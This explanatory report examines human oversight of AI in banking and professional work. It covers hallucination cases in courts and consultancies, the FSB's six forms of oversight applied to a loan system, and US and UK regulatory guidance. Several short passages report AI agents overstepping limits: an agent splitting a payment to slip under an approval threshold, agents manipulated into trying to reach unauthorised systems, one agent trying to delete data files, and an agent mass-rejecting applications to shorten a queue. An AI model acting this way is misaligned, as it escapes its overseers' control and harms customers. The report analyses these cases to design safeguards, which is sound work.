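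A regulatory return is a set of figures that a bank regularly files with its supervisor. The reasoning step in preparing one is deciding how a rule applies. Suppose a rule counts a company as small if its whole group has sales below €50 million. The packaging company, with sales of €42 million, would qualify on its own but not as part of a large group. If the model applies the limit to the company alone, it will put the loan in the wrong category, but the bank's total lending will still match its ledger. To catch the error, a checker would need the text of the rule and the company's ownership records as well as the ledger.

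One misreading would put every such loan in the wrong category, so a specialist should check the interpretation once and let a program apply it. Some companies already use models for similar work. The law firm KJK (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says that ON Semiconductor drafts large parts of its financial reports with generative AI and that Hewlett Packard Enterprise is piloting its own platform for first drafts of financial statements.

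Central bank policy analysis still needs a person to check it because it has to explain causes. Suppose inflation rises from 2% to 4% and a model's draft attributes the rise to strong consumer demand, which would support raising interest rates. If the real cause is an oil shortage, higher rates won't produce more oil and may put people out of work. Both explanations fit the inflation figure, so to choose between them economists would look at which prices rose, wages, business surveys, and estimates from other models. At least one economist should look at this evidence before reading the draft.

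The cost rule helps little here because nobody knows how often such analysis is wrong. The outcome may not reveal an error, since no one can observe what would have happened under a different interest rate. But redoing the analysis takes little effort compared with the harm a mistaken rate decision could do, so a central bank can justify redoing it.

South Africa's government failed at a much easier check. It withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 after the news site News24 noticed fake footnotes. ITWeb Brainstorm reported that the communications minister called this an "unacceptable lapse" and that two officials were under suspension. The officials who prepared the draft should have looked up each footnote in a library catalogue or journal archive, which would probably have taken a day or two.

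### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a refund.

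In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, member Christopher Rivers found the airline responsible for everything on its website, rejecting its argument that it was not liable for information from a chatbot. He also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

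PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case as the moment when companies' liability for AI hallucinations became clear. But *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision doesn't establish whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older system with scripted answers. The legal point is the same either way, and would apply equally to a bank whose language model misquotes a mortgage charge.

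Air Canada's staff should have checked the chatbot's answers against the airline's own bereavement page. They could have kept a list of questions about each policy and asked the chatbot those questions whenever the policy or the software changed.

If each error costs C$812, reviewers catch 60% of errors and each review costs an illustrative C$5, reading every answer before it goes out would save money only if more than about 1% of answers contained such an error. The total harm is also greater than the airline's loss, because most misinformed customers probably don't take a company to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

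### Deloitte's footnotes

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for people on jobseeker benefits. The final report, published in July 2025, cited two books under the name of the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had written neither, and an article by another academic that apparently does not exist either. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025) in Fortune. Neither Deloitte nor the government spotted the problem. Newsday reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media that the report was "full of fabricated references".

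In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said its staff had used AI at the end of the project. They entered the list of sources and the draft citations and asked for citations in the correct style. They also asked for a shorter version of their summary of the court case. The team had been trained to check outputs against source materials, but a review corrected only some of the errors.

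When a language model formats text, it writes the whole text again and can change the content. Few firms would have made reviewing this task a priority, because it looks like one with a low error rate and little to lose. Deloitte's team should have compared the finished references with the list they had entered. If the invented books came from the model, as Deloitte's account implies, they would have been missing from that list, and a short program could have flagged them.

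Another citation gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title. The journalist who raised the errors also objected that the article did not support the point Deloitte cited it for. A person would have had to read the article to judge that.

In letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the client asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11 because it had paid for a professional-quality report. It also complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling it that AI had caused them. Deloitte agreed to repay the instalment and corrected the report, but maintained that the errors did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. Under the cost rule, a 5% risk of losing that payment would have justified spending about A$4,400 on a check that caught 90% of such errors.

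Other consultancies had similar trouble in 2026. International Accounting Bulletin reports that EY withdrew a study of loyalty-scheme fraud that cited a non-existent McKinsey report. The study also gave $200 billion as both the size of the loyalty market and the value of unredeemed points, which an editor could have noticed without opening any sources. OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) records false citations in a KPMG report on AI, and OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) records them in four PwC reports.

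These false references are embarrassing whether or not AI wrote them. The evidence that it did is weaker for EY and PwC than for Deloitte, which confirmed it. The EY and PwC findings came from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, and the OECD's monitor uses AI to write its summaries.

### Invented cases in court

The best-documented failures come from courts, because judges describe them in written rulings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and in June 2023 the court imposed a $5,000 penalty. It found they had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements afterwards. The lawyers should have looked up each case in a law report or a court database, which takes a few minutes.

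Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By late November 2026, it held 2,334.

New cases may have become less frequent. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and considers the number of cases small overall. The recent figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions. If the quarterly counts cover the whole database, he must have added about 230 older cases since December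 2025.

None of this gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. It can also be unclear whether AI produced an invented case. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief whose author denied using generative AI to write the section containing them. The court did not determine where they came from, but Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found that another tracker had listed the matter as an AI incident. The court referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify the authorities they cite whether or not they use AI.

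British counts are lower. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had made up. In another case, a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, apparently from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

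Fines alone give lawyers a weak reason to check. Among the US entries in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers and gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Suppose one AI-drafted brief in ten contains an invented case, and looking up a brief's 20 citations takes a lawyer 100 minutes at $300 an hour. The check costs $500 and, at the median, avoids an expected fine of at most $300. It is worthwhile only if the lawyer also considers the client's interests, the court's time and their own licence.

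Courts have added penalties more severe than a fine. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, a US appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In a New York case, a judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer who had filed false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

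People still have to check the output of specialist software. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court found that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately.

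Checking whether a case is described accurately takes longer than checking whether it exists. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that quotations he had attributed to real cases did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate description of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees, but someone still needed to open the decisions and compare the argument with what the judges had written.

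Invented authorities have also appeared in rulings, where the judge or arbitrator should have looked them up. Charlotin's database lists a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled in April 2026 because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. It also lists a financial dispute in India, in which an insolvency tribunal in Mumbai admitted the company Essel Infraprojects to insolvency proceedings. A lawyer for one of the company's directors alleged that most of the judgments cited in the order were unverifiable, and India's Supreme Court asked for a sworn list of them. As of May 2026, the use of AI was still only an allegation.

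In the clearest financial case of 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion with invented citations in the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy in April. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code and that the opposing law firm raised the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised nine days after filing, and 9fin, a financial news service, counted corrections across six documents.

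Sullivan & Cromwell admitted that its standard review had missed AI-generated errors in a motion, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors caused by AI hallucinations*. The lawyers responsible should have had someone compare every quotation with the Code and every citation with the published decision. The Code is public, so checking a quotation from it takes a minute or two.

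A reviewer also needs to receive the document in time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief with false authorities. The local lawyer said he had received it at the last minute, but took responsibility. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules, but fined only the other two.

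## Forms of human oversight proposed for finance, and their critics

If a bank decides who signs before it decides how the checking will work, its staff can end up in the Delaware lawyer's position, answering for work they had no time to check. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes six ways to arrange human oversight. The FSB published it for consultation on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October.

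The FSB's report contains 12 practices, four on the governance of a whole firm and eight on individual uses of AI from planning to operation (DIGIT, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, 2026). They are not binding. The FSB calls them a menu, and smaller firms or those with low-risk uses can apply only the relevant ones. The law firm Skadden still expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other market firms in Europe, Asia and North America, asked the FSB to present its examples as optional so that supervisors don't turn them into requirements (GFMA, 2026). The FSB (2026) also published replies from American, German and Spanish banking associations and from insurers.

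Practice 10 covers human oversight. In the June draft, the FSB advised firms to match oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The final version is stricter about higher-risk uses and about when agents must seek approval. It replaces the "synthetic employees" comparison, which GFMA had opposed, with a warning that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", as The Express Tribune reported. For example, an agent told to shorten the queue of loan applications might reject every incomplete one instead of asking for the missing documents.

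### Six forms of oversight on one loan system

The June draft lists six common forms and allows for others.

| Form | What the person does | FSB's example or intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves every decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Supervises with the help of other AI | Responding to automated alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | Steps in periodically or when needed | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer seems frustrated |
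| Human-in-command | Decides how much the system may do by itself | Setting limits for AI agents |
| Kill switch | Stops or restricts the system | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Reconsiders a decision after an appeal | Hearing a customer's appeal against a refused loan |

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a month from companies. An AI system reads each company's accounts, writes a memo and decides. It gets 20 decisions seriously wrong. In one, it misreads the packaging company's €21 million debt as €12 million because of a poor scan, and approves the loan. Later, a software update makes the system count money that owners have lent to their own companies as bank debt, and it starts refusing sound family firms. All the figures are invented.

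In **human-in-the-loop** oversight, a credit officer approves each decision before the bank tells the applicant. At 20 minutes per decision, this takes 333 hours a month, or more than two full-time jobs. An officer who compares the memo with a clean copy of the accounts will find the wrong debt figure. If officers catch 70% of the errors, 6 of the 20 remain. The FSB considers this form appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed. Officers are less likely to detect the faulty update, because each refusal looks prudent by itself and an officer who sees only a few family firms may not notice a pattern.

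With **AI-in-the-loop** oversight, a second AI system checks each decision and alerts an officer if something looks wrong. If it detects 14 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound decisions, the officer gets 63 alerts, which take 21 hours to review. If the officer recognises 80% of the real errors flagged, since the alerts show where to look, the bank catches 11 errors. Reviewing every decision would catch 14 but take about 16 times as long.

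The FSB expects that firms may need AI systems to monitor other AI systems as they use AI for more tasks. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* links the FSB's recommendations to the limits on how much people can review. But if the monitoring system misreads the same scan, it raises no alert, and no officer opens the packaging company's file.

**Human-on-the-loop.** The system sends most decisions straight to applicants. An officer handles the cases in which it reports low confidence and reviews the overall results every week. This is closer to AI-in-the-loop than the names suggest, since both can rely on alerts, but here the system normally acts without waiting for anyone. In the packaging company's case, the system reports high confidence in the misread figure, so the loan is approved without going to an officer.

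The faulty update is much easier to detect in the weekly results. The bank decides about 230 applications a week and normally refuses 30% of them. Chance alone moves that share by about three percentage points in a typical week (√(0.3 × 0.7 / 230) = 0.03), so a jump to 40% is a clear warning, although by then the bank has wrongly refused about 23 companies.

Under **human-in-command** oversight, the head of lending decides in advance what the system may do. It might approve loans of up to €250,000 itself and pass larger loans and all refusals to an officer. The packaging company's application would therefore go to an officer. Nobody checks the small approvals individually, so this form catches none of the errors in them, but it does limit the damage, including from kinds of error that nobody foresaw. The bank also needs a limit on the total the system may approve, because a single fault affecting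 200 loans of €250,000 would put €50 million at risk.

**Kill switch.** When the loan refusal rate jumps, a manager can turn off the whole system, or only automatic refusals, and hand those cases to staff. The FSB counts both full shutdown and gradual handover as kill switches. A kill switch doesn't detect errors or reverse past decisions, and it requires people who can take over. Before the regional bank in the FSB's case study had an AI tool, a preliminary loan proposal took more than a day. At one day each, 1,000 applications a month would need about 50 people. A bank that has moved those people to other jobs will hesitate to use the switch, even when it should.

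**Contestability.** A company the bank has refused can ask a person to reconsider. The owner of a family firm can explain that the "debt" is the family's own money, which an officer might not have known. If a tenth of the 23 companies wrongly refused each week appeal, the bank hears from about two of them, and two similar complaints might be enough to reveal the faulty update. Appeals won't reveal wrong approvals, because a company that got its loan, like the packaging company, has no reason to appeal.

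Applicants are also less likely to appeal if they don't know why the bank refused them or that it used AI. GFMA says that IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, plans to examine disclosure in capital markets, among other subjects.

Banks can combine these forms. The FSB's draft suggested that firms define in advance what would make them switch between them, such as a fall in performance or a user's request. The bank could let the system decide small loans, but automatically require human approval of every refusal again whenever the weekly refusal rate rises above 36%. If the normal rate is 30%, chance alone would trigger this about once a year.

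### Ability, authority and incentive

None of these arrangements works if the person lacks the ability, authority or incentive to intervene, the FSB's three conditions for meaningful oversight.

For the loan system, ability means the officer understands company accounts, knows what the system tends to get wrong, and has the original documents and enough time to read them. Authority means the officer can refuse a loan the system has approved without first persuading the sales department. Incentive means the officer doesn't lose a bonus for finding an error. The FSB's draft recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

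It also recommends that the staff who monitor a system after launch should not be those who designed it, a sensible precaution against people assessing their own work. For low-risk uses, however, GFMA wants business units to be able to test and monitor their own systems without the separate risk and compliance staff who would normally challenge them. This would save the bank money, but it might mean that nobody outside the unit checks whether the use is low-risk.

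The FSB also suggests recording when people override the AI and using those decisions to improve both the system and the oversight. This could go wrong if the officers are inattentive. If they approve the packaging company's loan along with everything else, their approval enters the records as evidence that the system read the accounts correctly, and a bank that trains the system on those records will reinforce the mistake.

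### Spot checks, value limits and override rates

The draft's extra measures for generative AI and agents include periodic spot checks of outputs for consistency over time. Suppose an officer thoroughly checks 50 randomly chosen loan memos each month and starts an investigation if two or more contain a serious error. With a true error rate of 1%, the officer would start an investigation in about 9% of months, rising to about 72% if an update raised the error rate to 5%. The bank would therefore probably notice the change within two months, but it would have sent out most of the faulty decisions by then. Spot checks can help a bank decide whether to keep trusting a system, but they do little to protect a particular customer.

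For agents that make payments, the FSB suggests human approval or two authorisations above a set value. A value limit can cover much of the money with few reviews. If a bank makes 50 loans of €1 million and 950 of €50,000, reviewing the 50 largest covers just over half of the money with 5% of the reviews.

An agent could evade such a limit without anyone intending it to. If payments above €10,000 need approval and the agent's instructions stress speed, it might split a €30,000 payment into four of €7,500. The bank should apply the limit to the total paid to each recipient over a period, and have the payment system enforce it, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. The draft also suggests giving agents no access to payment systems and having a person execute the transactions.

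The final report gives another reason for technical limits. According to DIGIT, a test at a large life insurer found that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. A person who approves only the agent's final output might never see such an attempt. The June draft recommends recording which tools and data agents use and watching for access the task doesn't require. For instance, an agent assessing one company's loan doesn't need to open thousands of other customers' records.

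The FSB suggests analysing how often people override the system, to find out whether they are really checking it. If an officer approves every recommendation unchanged, the bank should investigate whether the officer is rubber-stamping. Constant overrides may mean that the agent is working towards the wrong goal.

The value of this analysis depends on how often the system makes serious errors. Suppose a careful officer catches 70% of serious errors and never changes a sound memo. If 2% of memos contain a serious error, the officer has only a 6% chance of approving 200 in a row without a change (0.986²⁰⁰), so such a run is suspicious. If a better model makes serious errors in 0.1% of memos, the same officer has an 87% chance of such a run (0.9993²⁰⁰), and the override rate hardly helps distinguish careful officers from those who approve everything.

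Planted errors, which airports already use to test their screeners, would solve this problem. An officer who catches 70% of errors has about a 0.2% chance of missing five planted ones in a row, however good the model is. Planted errors would also expose an officer who makes occasional pointless changes to look busy.

### The case against approving each output

According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives of the Bank of England and the FSB are among the regulators who want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process instead of relying on a person to approve each output. Another version of the article names IOSCO instead of the FSB. In the loan system, an officer who sees one finished memo at a time does not control other parts of the process, including the quality of the scans, the instructions to the model, the testing of updates and the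 handling of appeals.

This criticism is consistent with the experiments on automation bias and with most of Practice 10, which lists human-in-the-loop as only one of six options.

Human review can make results worse. IAPP's *Human in the loop in AI risk management*, from an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of software that enhances photographs by objective criteria, where constant human intervention would probably add errors. The same could happen with loans. Suppose a system gets 5 decisions in 1,000 wrong, and an officer corrects 3 of them but also wrongly changes 1% of the 995 sound decisions, about 10. The bank then has about 12 wrong decisions instead of 5. An officer this accurate would reduce errors only if the system were wrong more than about 1.6% of the time.

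This calculation treats all errors alike, though a bank would accept several needless refusals to avoid one disastrous loan. But it shows why a review that helped with an older model might do harm with a better one. IAPP also complains that people use the phrase "human in the loop" without specifying the expertise required. A credit analyst might spot that an owner's loan isn't bank debt, and a software engineer might recognise that an update caused the error, but few people could do both.

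*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies and makes a more fundamental objection, that people mostly cannot perform the oversight expected of them. Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because the presence of a person makes it seem safe to use an algorithm that officials would otherwise have rejected. They also make it easier to blame the person overseeing the algorithm than those who chose it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public gets a say.

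Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to lending. A supervisor might object to a system that wrongly refuses one sound company in ten, yet accept it once the bank requires an officer's signature. If the officer rarely overturns a refusal, applicants are little better off. The FSB's draft partly meets this objection by asking firms to assess for themselves whether their overseers are effective, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and doesn't require evidence before launch.

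### What the industry wants

GFMA agrees with the regulators that firms should judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists. It asked the FSB to avoid wording that could require human oversight in every case. For low-risk uses and internal productivity tools, it prefers automated controls, alerts, comparisons with other models and independent testing over manual reviews that add no value.

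That is reasonable for something like a meeting summary, and the cost rule for deciding when to review gives much the same answer. The argument isn't wrong just because GFMA's members would save money by dropping reviews. A more serious problem is that GFMA also wants each firm to choose how to assess materiality. A bank might class a customer chatbot as low-risk because one wrong answer costs it little, even if thousands of customers receive the same wrong answer.

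GFMA's reply also raises a problem for anyone who wants to replace individual approvals with responsibility for the whole process. Banks get most of their language models from a few suppliers, who don't give them access to training data or testing methods. According to GFMA, banks may also lack the bargaining power to demand better terms. If a supplier changes the model without warning and the loan system starts refusing family firms, the bank's responsible executive has to answer for a change they didn't make or know about.

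GFMA proposes that suppliers report important model changes promptly and that banks and suppliers divide responsibility more explicitly. The FSB had already advised firms to ask potential suppliers how much human oversight they provide when updating a model. The bank would still need to test the updated system itself. It could keep 200 old applications with known correct decisions, including some from family firms with loans from their owners, and rerun them after every update and at regular intervals in between. The bank would then depend less on the supplier to report changes.

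GFMA also argues that approval before launch is not enough for agents, because what they can do may change afterwards, so firms need to monitor them continuously while they run. This supports the regulators' focus on the process, but it also requires someone to keep doing the work after approval.

### Responsibility still needs a working check

Making an executive responsible for the whole loan process prevents errors only indirectly, by giving the executive a reason to pay for better scans, tests and reviewers. The system can still refuse a sound company, and the executive is held accountable only if somebody discovers the mistake.

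In lending, that reason can be weak, because the executive sees the cost of checking every month but may never see what unchecked errors cost the bank. The packaging company might not default for three years, and by then the executive may have moved to another bank. A wrongly refused family firm may borrow elsewhere, so that nobody at the bank ever learns of the error.

So the critics have a good case against relying on a person's signature on each output, but not against checking outputs before they reach a customer. Whoever is responsible for the process still has to choose a check for each kind of error. A program can compare the debt figure with a separate copy of the accounts, and a weekly count of refusals can reveal the faulty update. Neither check can show whether the packaging company would survive losing its largest customer, so a credit officer should still review that loan before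 the bank pays out.

A bank that wants to stop approving small loans by hand can test the change first. It could run 100 old applications, 20 of them with planted errors, through both the existing reviews and the proposed automated checks. If officers missed 6 errors and the automated checks missed 12, the executive would have to explain why the saving justified missing 6 more errors.

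## What national and regional regulators expect of firms

The FSB's practices aren't binding, so a bank's obligations depend on where it does business. Suppose a bank uses the same tool to draft credit memos in New York, London, Frankfurt, Singapore, Hong Kong and Jersey. In New York, the main guidance on bank models doesn't cover the tool. In London, a named executive can be personally liable if the bank breaks the rules. The European Union (EU) has passed a law requiring human oversight, but it has postponed the rules for credit scoring until December 2027, and those rules won't cover loans to companies. None of these authorities has set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

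### United States: guidance that leaves generative AI out

American regulators use "model risk" to mean the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. From 2011, banks managed it under guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued it to them with a bulletin, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

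The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". According to a footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools are still subject to the general expectations for banks.

The exclusion has odd results when a bank combines tools. Suppose a language model extracts figures from the packaging company's accounts and a statistical model uses them to estimate the chance of default. The guidance covers only the statistical model. If the language model enters debt of €12 million instead of €21 million, the estimated chance of default will be too low, even though the statistical model works as designed. The regulators list input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk, so a bank following the guidance would check the extracted figures.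 But the guidance doesn't apply if a credit officer reads the same wrong figure in a memo.

Parts of the Federal Reserve's guidance would still be useful for language models. It recommends "effective challenge", or critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. The FSB's three conditions for meaningful oversight are similar, but they include incentive instead of independence. Effective challenge applies to the model over its whole life, not to each output. An independent analyst who tests the memo tool on 100 old applications is therefore closer to effective challenge than an officer who signs a new memo.

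The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. If a statistical model gives each of 1,000 companies a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default, and 40 defaults would be a clear warning. This method works badly for memos, because the packaging company may well repay its loan even though the memo invented a supply contract. The bank therefore has to check the memo against the documents instead of waiting for the outcome.

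Banks don't have to follow any of this. The regulators say that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, but they can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or is an unsafe or unsound practice. They also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative AI and agents. The request was still only planned in July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA.

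An article in American Banker criticizes the regulators for removing an expectation without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its generative AI. The article also complains that nobody has settled which named person is responsible for each AI agent.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin issued on 4 November, fills part of the gap with a framework for the agency's examiners, aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The title comes from the executive order that told federal agencies to use this term for AI. The term applies to AI systems of any capability, including the memo-drafting tool.

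It has 16 components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Pillar | What examiners look at | Example for a loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It drafts memos but cannot approve loans |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | A wrong debt figure leads to a bad €12 million loan |
| Control | What prevents harmful actions | An officer approves each loan before the bank pays |
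| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The head of lending receives the error rate every month |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Staff can write memos themselves |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Auditors test officers with planted errors |

The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Banks may therefore classify a use by its possible consequences, how much authority the AI has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. This is broadly the same reasoning as the cost rule for deciding when review is worthwhile.

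Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's component on human control. The OCC uses human-in-the-loop in the same sense as the FSB, and describes a human on the loop as someone with both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". If a payment is final within seconds and a manager is alerted an hour later, the manager doesn't meet the second condition, even with the authority to intervene.

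The level of human involvement may depend on the consequences, the system's autonomy, how reversible its actions are and how many it takes. A high number of actions can be a reason for either less or more human involvement. If an agent makes 6,000 payments a day and each takes two minutes to approve, the bank needs 25 people working eight hours each, so it will prefer monitoring to approving every payment. But a fault in 1% of payments would affect 60 customers a day, which is a reason for closer control. A value limit combined with an automatic stop could meet both concerns.

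Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring under the OCC's framework may address both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. Random sampling can show that average performance is good but still miss a rare, serious error. A sample of 100 memos has only about a 10% chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 memos (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Testing the tool on deliberately difficult cases, such as poor scans and companies with unusual debts, would be more likely to find it.

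The OCC's framework doesn't bind banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks will probably do so anyway, since it lists what an examiner may ask about. The wording is mostly "may" and "could", which leaves a lot to the examiner's judgment. Under the governance component, for example, a board may establish a separate appetite for AI risk, but the OCC doesn't require one.

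The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. Most organisations practise human-in-the-loop oversight this way. The OCC does not say how many errors the reviewer found.

### When American examiners can object

In August, the OCC and FDIC adopted a rule that limits when examiners can formally require a bank to fix a weak control. It took effect on 2 November 2026. Examiners impose such requirements through a notice called a "matter requiring attention". According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), they can now issue one only for a practice that has caused or risks material harm to the bank's financial condition, or for a violation of banking laws or regulations.

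Suppose a bank with $2 billion of capital loses a $12 million loan because nobody noticed an error in a memo. The loss is 0.6% of its capital, and an examiner would struggle to call that material. The examiner could do so much more easily if the same fault affected a third of the bank's business loans, but by then the bank would have made the loans. Errors that break the law are different because they can matter even if the bank loses nothing. US lenders have to tell consumers the specific reasons for refusing them credit, so a made-up reason in a refusal letter could be a violation.

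The law firm Crowell & Moring warns banks not to read too much into the change. The standards of prudent risk management have not changed, and examiners keep their discretion over a bank's ratings. State supervisors can still act, and individual directors and officers remain exposed.

### Brokers and the FINRA report

FINRA's 2026 annual oversight report has a section on generative AI. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules apply to brokers whatever technology they use. A firm that relies on a language model to supervise its staff or write to clients still has to supervise properly and communicate fairly.

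FINRA describes hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact, such as a misreading of a rule or wrong data about a client or the market. It suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. It warns about agents that act without human validation and approval, and asks firms to consider where an agent needs a person in the loop.

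The logs are probably the most valuable of these suggestions. Suppose an assistant tells clients that a fund charges 0.2% a year when it charges 1.2%, a difference of $500 a year on a $50,000 investment. A log won't catch the first error, but it makes later ones much easier to correct, because the firm can find every client who received the wrong figure instead of waiting for complaints. The firm can also check whether the errors began with a new version of the model.

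### United Kingdom: existing rules and named managers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, has decided against rules specific to AI. On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contacts with the industry and its schemes for testing AI. The examples help firms apply existing rules.

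LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says firms liked the FCA's promise not to add rules but wanted examples because they found it hard to tell what the existing rules required in new situations. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on what senior managers need to know about AI to be accountable for the harm it causes. The FCA's examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

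The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Human approval of a chatbot's answers doesn't settle whether a bank has complied, so the bank also has to look at what happened to the customers who received them. If the chatbot repeatedly and wrongly tells borrowers that they can repay a mortgage early without a charge, they lose the same amount whether or not an employee approved the wording.

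The Senior Managers and Certification Regime holds individuals accountable. When a firm breaks a rule in an area a senior manager is responsible for, the FCA can act against that manager personally if it can show that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The manager doesn't have to check any outputs. For the loan system, reasonable steps might include having staff test each software update, reading the results and adding reviewers when the catch rate falls. These actions would be much stronger evidence of reasonable steps than a file of signed memos.

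The regime suits regulators who want firms to take responsibility for the whole process rather than approve each output. It is harder to apply when a supplier controls part of the process. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA sees a risk of firms depending too heavily on their AI providers.

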